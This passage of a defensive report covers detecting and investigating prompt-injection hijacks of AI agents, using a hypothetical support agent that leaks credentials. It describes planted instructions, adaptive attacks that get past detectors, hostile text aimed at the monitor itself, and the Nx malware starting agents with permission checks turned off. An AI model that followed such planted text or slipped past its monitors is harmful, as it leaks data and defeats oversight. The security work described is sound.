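Zero false alarms in 260 harmless tasks does not mean a false positive rate of zero. If the real rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarm in 260 independent tasks is (1 − p)^260. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result satisfies:

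(1 − p)^260 = 0.05

p ≈ 3/260 ≈ 1.2%

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 10,000 sessions a day, a rate near 1.2% would produce about 115 false alarms. If an outsider hijacked one session a day, fewer than 1% of alerts would again be real. The calculation also treats the 260 tasks as a random sample of Uber's work, which they were not.

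Results from Uber's own computers are less tidy than those from the benchmark. Analysts there labelled the alerts that reached them as follows:

- 34% were true.
- 17% were true but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security testers had caused them.
- 49% were false, largely from complicated sessions such as the analysis of a big codebase.

*ADR* notes that many of the false alerts were cautious escalations of difficult but harmless sessions, but an analyst still has to read each one. Without the total number of alerts, nobody can convert the 49% into a false positive rate. The labels also cover only sessions that raised an alert, so they don't show how many attacks the system missed.

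Most of the true alerts concerned exposed credentials. ADR found hundreds that had accidentally left the company's network, and Uber had the owners replace them. Finding a password in a prompt doesn't require comparing the request with the actions. Uber later moved much of this work to a hook that uses no language model and searches each prompt for text that looks like a secret before the prompt reaches the agent. Of the 212 items the hook flagged, 206 (97.2%) were real credentials.

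There is less evidence from daily use that this comparison works, because the paper describes no hijack by a real outsider. In one test, Uber's engineers re-created Zenity's Jira attack, which closely resembles Dana's case, and ADR flagged the planted instructions, the reading of credentials and the outgoing transfer. ADR also caught a staged attack in an internal security exercise.

### Checking each action before it runs

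Uber's system examines a session after the fact, whereas Claude Code's auto mode compares the request with each risky action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking, then a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

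| Test | Measure | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data thefts | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 0.4% rate is per tool call, while ADR's rates are per task. If errors were independent, a session with 28 checked calls would have about an 11% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.996^28). Claude Code can tolerate this because a blocked agent usually finds another way to proceed, but the rate would be too high for a security team that sent every block to an analyst.

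This design lets an agent read files without a check, so Dana's agent could still have opened `credentials.txt`. The classifier would have checked the outgoing message and probably blocked it, because her request didn't require sending anything.

Anthropic has since compared auto mode with human approval in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the study, 1,053 paid testers did a coding task in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. For investigators, a logged approval is therefore poor evidence that an employee considered the action.

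The same article reports tests by two outside companies. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

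The second result is weak evidence about the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average. The Codex results give a better idea of what a reviewer adds. Attacks on OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time with its automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the article appeared.

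A detector can also look for drift inside the model. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) trains probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it prepares a tool call. In its tests, the probes caught 97% to 100% of hijacks at a 5% false positive rate. With one decision per session, that false positive rate would produce about 500 false alarms in 10,000 sessions. To run the probes, a company needs access to the model's internals, which it normally lacks with a hosted product such as Cowork.

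### Attacks spread over several sessions

An attacker can split the work across sessions so that none contains an obvious mismatch between the request and the actions. In one session, an agent lists a system's configuration files. In another, it summarises one of them for internal documentation, and a week later it sends the summary to an outside address as a status report. A detector that checks each session separately may flag none of them.

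*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, April 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a language model can connect such steps. It has 26 attack scenarios and 28 harmless ones, each with a written policy for the agent. Half of the harmless scenarios are structured like attacks, for example with a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request.

Azarafrooz also made a harder version. Where a judge model could recognise an attack from one session, a second model reworded the user's messages to sound authorised, while keeping the web addresses, file paths and tool names. It repeated this up to six times per session or until the judge stopped objecting. Azarafrooz then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 three different views of the same scenarios:

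| What the model received | Attacks caught (of 26) | Caught after rewording | Ordinary scenarios flagged (of 14) | Attack-like but harmless scenarios flagged (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| All sessions in one log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| A selection of up to 50 messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

In the last row, the model read only the messages that a ranking program had ranked as most unusual. This selection improved recall and reduced false alarms. The complete log never filled more than 15% of the model's context window, so the model had received all the evidence when it overlooked attacks among the routine messages.

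The differences are suggestive at best. After rewording, the 95% confidence interval is 54% to 86% for 19 of 26 and 35% to 71% for 14 of 26, so the two overlap considerably. All the scenarios are artificial, and models from one company did the judging and the rewording.

Azarafrooz uses information theory to argue that detectors should examine prompts as they arrive instead of logs written afterwards. Let G be the attacker's goal, P the incoming prompt, E what the agent and its tools do, and L the resulting log. If each depends only on the one before it, they form a chain:

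G → P → E → L

No step in such a chain can add information about the goal, so

I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

where I(G; P) is the amount of information that the prompt carries about the goal. There is a practical argument too, since a check on the prompt can act before any damage occurs, while a SIEM query runs afterwards.

This reasoning applies when the attacker types the prompts. In Dana's case, the incoming prompt is her own harmless request, which carries no information about the attacker's goal. The attacker's words arrive in the ticket, so a detector would have to treat everything the agent reads as part of the incoming prompt. The inequality also describes only the information available, and a model may not be able to use all of it. In Azarafrooz's results, the model that received every message did worse than the one that received at most 50.

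### Attackers who adapt

Most of these figures come from attacks that were not tailored to the detector. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could revise their texts in response to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to let almost no attacks through, but the revised attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

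The 12 defenses included four detectors that screen text for hostile instructions and a comparison check that runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the content it read must have prompted them. This check is similar to the comparison in the table for Dana's session, but most of the adapted attacks got past it.

Attackers can adapt to a defense without inside knowledge of it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave an automated attacker only six rounds of revision and told it only how often each attempt succeeded. PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the revised attacks succeeded. DRIFT limits an agent to a plan derived from the request and asks a model whether new instructions conflict with the task. Attack success rose less against DRIFT,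 from 2.6% to 6.4%, but it also made agents less useful. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.2% to 45.6%.

Other checks on actions show a similar pattern. *SIEVE* (2025) judges whether an action is relevant and necessary to the user's task. When an attacker that knew its scoring policy rewrote each attack once, the attack success rate rose only from 5.94% to 7.5%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examines Progent, which enforces limits on tool calls outside the model. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-written adaptive attack succeeded no more often. However, the share of office tasks completed fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. A single rewrite or hand-written attack is a much milder test than the one by Nasr and colleagues.

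Checks on an agent's actions probably stay effective longer than checks on the text it reads, because an attacker can keep rewording a planted paragraph but still needs the agent to send the data somewhere. A security team could keep the agent useful by having the check only raise alerts instead of blocking actions, but the legitimate actions it would have blocked would then cause false alarms.

Better models are also better at carrying out attacks. Kurakin and colleagues used teams of AI agents that shared notes while searching for texts that would make a model call an unrelated tool. The most resistant model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, called the unrelated tool in 34 of 100 scenarios when the attackers had up to 320 tries. The researchers had switched off Google's protections outside the model, so the result applies to the model alone, not a complete product.

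An outsider attacking Dana's company has a harder job than these researchers did, because the outsider can't see the company's alerts and every failed ticket gives the security team another chance to notice the attack. But the outsider can first practise on a private copy of the same agent. *ADR* reports no test against an attacker who adapts to the finished detector, so its recall may be lower than 67% against a determined attacker.

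### Vague requests

The comparison works for Dana because "summarise this ticket" is specific. If she had written "deal with this ticket", the agent's next actions would legitimately depend on the ticket's contents. A customer might ask for a refund, a new password or a copy of a contract, and the detector would have to work out which of these Dana meant to allow.

Ma and colleagues measured this effect by grouping tasks according to how much the user left open. With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. The gap remained when filters were added: with PIGuard, revised attacks succeeded in 54.2% of the open-ended cases and 17.3% of the fully specified ones. When a user asks an agent to carry out whatever a document contains, a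 planted task can look like any other entry.

Anthropic found a related weakness in auto mode. In most of the missed cases it examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Changes to the classifier's instructions have not fixed this without causing worse problems elsewhere.

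*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary on besthub.dev, describes a harsher test that varied how specific the requests were. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%. This miss rate is weak evidence about ordinary use because a language model did much of the labelling and some of the actions never reached the classifier.

Employees could help by naming the action they want and its limits, for example "draft a reply to this customer, but don't send it". That gives the detector more detail to compare with the agent's actions, but makes the agent less convenient to use.

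### Planted steps that resemble the task

Some hijacks create almost no gap between the request and the actions. For example, an attacker might plant an instruction to include another customer's address in a reply. If Dana had asked her agent to answer the ticket, every tool call would seem to fit her request, and only the content of the reply would be wrong.

Some researchers try to judge the planted instruction instead of the action. *AlignSentinel* (2026) separates instructions that fit the agent's task from those that don't, because an email or manual may contain harmless instructions. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests whether a tool call results from the user's task or from content the agent read. Both try to draw the right distinction, but a planted instruction such as "include the address on file" could fit the task of answering a customer. An honest customer's question would also influence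 which records the agent looks up.

A narrower check may work better here. The company could compare the customer number on the ticket with the numbers on the records the agent opened, and hold any reply from a session where they differ. This wouldn't require inferring anyone's intentions, and rewording the ticket wouldn't defeat it. But someone would have to anticipate this particular theft and write the check. The check would also delay replies to customers who have legitimate business with someone else's account.

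### When the monitor reads the hostile text

A monitor that reads the ticket can fall for the same trick as the agent. The hidden paragraph could address the monitor and claim that the security team had approved the transfer. ADR's models read tool results and the agent's reasoning, so the attacker's words and a hijacked agent's excuses can reach them.

Azarafrooz includes two versions of this attack in the benchmark. In one, messages that each look harmless form an instruction to the reviewing model when they are joined into a single log. In the other, the attacker adds a final session claiming that the earlier ones were an authorised exercise. If the detector withdraws its alert in response, the benchmark counts a miss, because the detector can't verify the claim.

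Anthropic reduces the risk by withholding tool results and the agent's own explanations from auto mode's classifier, much as Chrome's goal-checking model receives only metadata. A separate scanner reads the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text, but doesn't decide what the agent may do. The classifier did worse on cases of overreach when Anthropic tried giving it the withheld text. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when Anthropic also withheld the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

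Withholding the ticket removes the right-hand column from the table for Dana's session. The classifier could still stop the outgoing message, but nobody could tell from what it sees whether an outsider had planted the instruction or the agent had overreached. It also couldn't recognise the other customer's address in a reply, because it wouldn't know whose ticket the agent was answering. The protection is also incomplete, because a hijacked agent can copy the attacker's words into the arguments of a tool call, which the classifier does read.

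A company could use a monitor that reads only the request and the tool calls to decide whether to block an action, since hostile text has fewer ways to reach that monitor. A second monitor that reads the whole session could then help an analyst trace where the instruction came from.

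## What past incidents left in the logs, and how a suspected hijack is investigated

Few published incident reports trace an agent's action back to the text that caused it. The incidents that people call attacks on AI agents include cases where an outsider's text redirected a working agent, researchers' demonstrations that this could happen, and thefts of an agent's credentials in which the thief never interacted with the agent.

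### A planted file in a Downloads folder

The case most similar to Dana's is from October 2026. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how, in the middle of a session, the company's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious JavaScript package called `function-color`. Investigators traced the instruction to install it to a file named `AGENTS.md` in the customer's Downloads folder.

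Coding agents read a file named AGENTS.md as project instructions when they start work in a folder. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes, with an instruction near the end to install the package. Forever caught the attempt before any code ran, but could not find out how the file had arrived. Forever built a web page that saved a file to Downloads without a click, but David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that this doesn't establish that the attacker used the same route.

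Forever then ran the attacker's file unchanged in an isolated virtual machine. Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a tool server to its computer-wide settings, so later sessions in any folder would load that server. Deleting `AGENTS.md` afterwards would not have undone that change.

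The information about the customer's machine comes from Forever, which sells agent monitoring. Forever also reports that, in a demonstration separate from the incident, a file it wrote made Claude Code leak a login token in about half of tests.

### Malware that started the agents itself

The attack on Nx, a popular tool for building software, had real victims. According to Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity, it began at about 22:32 UTC on 26 August 2025, when malicious versions of Nx appeared on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The malicious versions stayed there for just over five hours.

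A script in the package ran on installation and looked for AI tools already on the developer's computer, according to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*. It tried Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon's q, and prompted them to search for cryptocurrency wallets, login keys and files of passwords. Snyk found that the script started the tools with options such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turn off the usual checks, and had them list their findings in `/tmp/inventory.txt`.

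The malware uploaded what it stole to new repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts, with names beginning `s1ngularity-repository`. CyberInsider reports that GitHub began disabling these at 09:00 UTC on 27 August, about ten and a half hours after the attack began. Victims could easily search for both the inventory file and the repositories.

This was a confirmed attack but not an indirect prompt injection, because no employee had made a request that the agents could stray from. EDR would be the best record here, because its process tree would show that the package's install script started `claude`. A developer would normally start it from a terminal. The agent's own log could mislead an investigator, because the prompt to look for login keys might appear there under the developer's name.

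Attackers can also change the agent's software. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that a tampered Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. An investigator would first check whether a computer had received version 2.1.312 or 2.1.313 from that marketplace. Telemetry from a tampered extension is poor evidence, because whoever altered the extension may have altered its reports too.

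### Stolen tokens and an agent nobody manipulated

Salesloft, a sales software company, offers an AI chat agent called Drift, which customers can connect to their Salesforce databases. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from those databases between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. The attacker did not need to send the chat agent any instructions.

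The theft affected up to 700 companies, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*. The attacker's database queries searched support cases for passwords and tokens, much as Dana's hijacked agent looked in a credentials file. Astrix's *Critical Update* (2025) traced one account's traffic to 180 addresses on Tor, a network that hides where its users are. A hijacked agent would normally connect from its usual address, so investigators would not have an unfamiliar address as a clue.

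Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, 11 days after the first known access, and revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to Field Effect. At first the breach seemed to involve only Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker also had tokens for Drift's email integration. According to Wiz, the attacker had used those tokens on a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August, 19 days earlier.

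### EchoLeak and the count of confirmed hijacks

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal company data by sending an employee an email. The employee did not have to click anything. Copilot could retrieve the email while answering an unrelated question, follow the instructions in it, and send out other material it had gathered for the answer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, that Microsoft finished its fix in May, and that the researchers published their findings in June.

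Microsoft said nobody had exploited the EchoLeak flaw outside tests, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, so there is no known incident to reconstruct. If someone had exploited it, Copilot's audit record might have listed the malicious email among the messages Copilot opened, and an investigator would then have known which messages to read.

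| Case | What happened to the agent | Main evidence | Time to discovery or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads file, October 2026 | It followed planted text until security software stopped it | Attempted installation; the planted file | Same session, though the file's age is unknown |
| Nx, August 2025 | Malware started it with a prompt | Inventory file; repositories in victims' accounts | 5 hours for the package; 10.5 hours for the repositories |
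| Drift, August 2025 | Nothing; a thief used its tokens | Database queries; network addresses | 11 days |
| EchoLeak, disclosed June 2025 | Researchers showed that an email could redirect it | No known incident | Not applicable |

Only the first of these is a reported attempt to hijack an employee's agent with planted text, and it failed. No one appears to have published the whole session from a confirmed case, including the employee's request, the planted text and the tool calls that followed.

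There is more evidence of attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) reports that Google and Forcepoint have found injections aimed at working AI systems. Microsoft found many links designed to plant product recommendations in an assistant's memory.

The small number of confirmed cases does not show that hijacks are rare. A company can confirm a hijack only if it kept the text that the agent read, and some vendors did not offer a way to do that until 2026. Victims also have little reason to publish transcripts full of private data, and a successful hijack may never raise an alert. Assuming that hundreds have gone unnoticed would be equally wrong, because nobody has reported how many sessions investigators examined without finding a hijack. With so few confirmed cases, detectors have had little testing on real attacks, and researchers have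 relied on staged ones such as Uber's re-created malicious ticket.

### Preserving the session and finding the request

Microsoft (2026) published a playbook in June for investigating its Copilot and Azure AI services. The investigator first identifies who used the system, when, and through which service, then works out what it accessed. The investigator weighs the alerts last because they are often ambiguous. According to TechInformed, the playbook treats Copilot's `JailbreakDetected` flag as a possible attack, not a confirmed one. It treats more than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour the same way, because a busy employee or an automated workflow could produce them.

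A suspected hijack also requires a search for the text behind it. In Dana's case, the investigation would have five steps:

1. Preserve the session and everything the agent read.
2. Establish what Dana asked for.
3. Find the text that changed the agent's course.
4. Find other agents that read the same text.
5. Revoke the credentials that the agent used or exposed.

If data is still leaving the company, the team should stop it immediately rather than wait for step 5. Disconnecting the computer from the network stops a local agent from sending more data and leaves its files in place. Wiping the computer or reinstalling the agent would destroy evidence.

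For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action to see what evidence the agent left. Most of it was in one hidden folder, `.openclaw`, where the session transcripts were the most informative. The folder also held old versions of the settings, the agent's memory files and its scheduled tasks. Some short-lived logs were in `/tmp/openclaw`, so an investigator who copied only the hidden folder would miss them.

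The investigator also needs the ticket as it stood at 09:14. A customer may be able to edit a ticket, and a web page can change at any time, so the current version may no longer contain the planted paragraph. Someone should immediately export any earlier versions the ticket system keeps, along with any vendor transcript due for deletion.

An action with no recent prompt behind it could still be something Dana requested. She might have mentioned the credentials file an hour earlier in the same session, or set up a recurring task months ago. OpenClaw stores the definitions of such tasks in `cron/jobs.json`, and a separate log records each run.

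### Finding the text that changed the agent's course

*AgentTracer*, a system that researchers described in October 2026, starts from the harmful event and goes back through the log to the user's most recent request before it. It identifies which tool calls between the two led to which others, then compares the calls with what the request authorised, including the type of action, its target and any limits the user set.

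In Dana's session, an investigator using this method would start with the outgoing message and work back through the file read to the opening of the ticket. The file read is the first step that was not needed to write a summary. The agent had opened only the ticket by then, so the investigator would read the ticket's text first.

The method works less well if the planted text came before the latest request. An instruction may have been in the agent's memory for weeks, and in the Codex case the settings would have carried the attack into sessions that never touched the Downloads folder. If the investigator finds nothing suspicious in the segment, the next places to look are the agent's memory, its settings and the descriptions of its tools.

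Investigators who find suspicious text still have to establish who wrote it, and the Alibaba Cloud case is an example of how they can check. According to The Hacker News, a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool began receiving 7,153 bytes of English text in place of some normal answers. The text contained a request for his AI agent to provide details such as his login name, the agent's task and its operating instructions.

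Malware on the developer's computer could have inserted the text, so he repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate. He also found no extra certificate on his Mac that would have let someone alter the traffic. The text appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifier. These checks pointed to Alibaba's service. The company later confirmed that it had sent the prompts, but nobody has shown that any agent complied with them.

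An investigator can also replay Dana's request on an isolated copy of the agent, using fake passwords, with and without the hidden paragraph. Each version needs several runs, because an agent's actions vary between runs. If the agent misbehaved in eight of ten runs with the paragraph and in none of ten without it, the paragraph would be the likely cause.

Failure to reproduce the hijack is weaker evidence. If the paragraph works with probability *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%. Ten harmless replays are therefore compatible with a paragraph that works a quarter of the time. The replay also has to use the same model version and tools, or the result may not apply to the original session.

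### Checking other agents

Other support workers' agents may have opened the same ticket. The investigator should search all sessions for the ticket number, including those that raised no alert, then check what each agent did next, since some will have ignored the paragraph.

The attacker may also have sent several tickets with different wording. A search for the outside address could find these, because the attacker may have used the same address in each one. If Dana's agent pasted the ticket into a shared document, another agent could still read the planted instruction there after the security team deleted the original.

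### Revoking the right credentials

Disabling Dana's account may not stop her agent. Some applications check an access token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. If the agent received a one-hour token at 09:50 and an administrator disabled Dana's account at 10:00, such an application would accept the token until 10:50.

Many agents also hold a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that they use to get new access tokens. It can keep working after 10:00 unless the authorization server checks Dana's status or revokes the token when someone disables her account. Tokens that other agents obtained through an exchange may also keep working, and an agent with its own account or API key does not depend on her login.

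The security team therefore has to match each measure to a danger:

| Measure | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Disable Dana's account | New logins as Dana | Requests with tokens that the agent already has |
| Revoke the agent's access and refresh tokens | The agent's requests, once each application recognises the change | Use of the passwords in `credentials.txt` |
| Change those passwords and keys | Logins with the stolen copies | Sessions that the thief has already opened |
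| Remove the ticket | New hijacks by that ticket | Instructions copied into memory, settings or other documents |

In the Drift case, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both kinds of token, according to Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign*. Wiz also advised customers to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift. The discovery about email tokens supports that advice, since a customer who had secured only the Salesforce connection would have left the email connection open.

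The *Agent Behavioral Incident Response Playbook* advises companies using Microsoft's products to respond to an agent that acts outside its normal limits by removing it from all its users, revoking its permissions in Entra, finding out who was affected and recalling any messages it sent. Recalling the message is unlikely to help Dana's company because the recipient is the attacker, so the team should assume that the attacker has read the passwords.

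### What containment costs

Broad containment is quick but disruptive. After the Drift theft, Salesforce disabled every integration with Salesloft's products, not just Drift. Administrators also had to disconnect and reconnect Drift by hand.

Dana's company could stop all 200 support agents until it understood the attack. The agents run about 670 sessions a day, so if each session saves ten minutes of work, stopping them for a day would add roughly 110 hours of work. Stopping only Dana's agent would add about half an hour a day, but the other 199 could still open the same ticket.

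A less disruptive measure would be to let the agents keep reading tickets and drafting replies, but block them from sending messages or opening the file store. Employees would do the blocked steps themselves for a day or two. Asking employees to approve each of the agents' steps instead would be less safe, since most testers in Anthropic's study let a clearly dangerous command through.

### When an employee says the agent did it

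Gruber and Hilgert describe the central question as what the agent did compared with "what the user requested, knew, or intended". Each of these three needs different evidence. A transcript can show what Dana requested. Records of approvals, and of what the agent told her, can help show what she knew. The logs mostly don't show what she intended, but later events may help show this, such as whether she had contact with the person who received the passwords.

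The same researchers sort an agent's actions into instructed, interpreted, autonomous and indeterminate. If Dana had told the agent to send the file, the action would be instructed. If she had written "deal with this ticket", the agent would have had to interpret her instruction, and she would bear less responsibility for a choice she might not have foreseen. The indeterminate category is useful because it lets an investigator record that there wasn't enough evidence to classify the action.

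No single finding settles the matter:

| Finding | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt under Dana's name asks for the passwords | She requested the theft | Malware entered the prompt, as in the Nx attack |
| The ticket contains instructions that match the agent's actions | An outsider hijacked the agent | Dana wrote the ticket from another account |
| Dana approved the outgoing message | She knew about it | She clicked without reading, or had approved the tool months earlier |
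| The transcript contains no planted text | The agent overreached, or she requested the action elsewhere | The transcript omitted an image or the end of a long document |
| No agent activity matches the file read | Dana or a thief opened the file | The agent's telemetry failed |

The strongest evidence in Dana's favour would be a transcript showing that her request was harmless, a ticket history showing that an outsider wrote the hidden paragraph, and tool calls that closely follow that paragraph. Her case would be stronger if the same ticket had hijacked colleagues' agents in a similar way. Evidence against her might include a direct request from her for the file, EDR records showing that she started the agent herself, and signs that she had edited the session files or turned off telemetry.

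*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way for the target of an unknown agent to find the account behind it, though tracing an agent to its owner does not establish who is responsible. The investigator secretly picks a random set of markers and hides them in content that the agent will read. If the agent reads them at time τ, the investigator asks AI vendors to search their logs from τ − δ to τ + δ, where δ allows for delays and inaccurate clocks. Each vendor gets a ranked list of matching candidates, which it can act on or pass to the investigator.

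If Dana's hijacked agent went on to attack another company, that search could lead to her account. It would correctly identify the agent, but not who gave it the instruction. Her employer should let her see and explain the relevant part of the session before it decides. If nobody preserved the ticket or the transcript, the investigator should record the cause as undetermined, because Dana cannot produce evidence that only her employer or its vendor could have kept.
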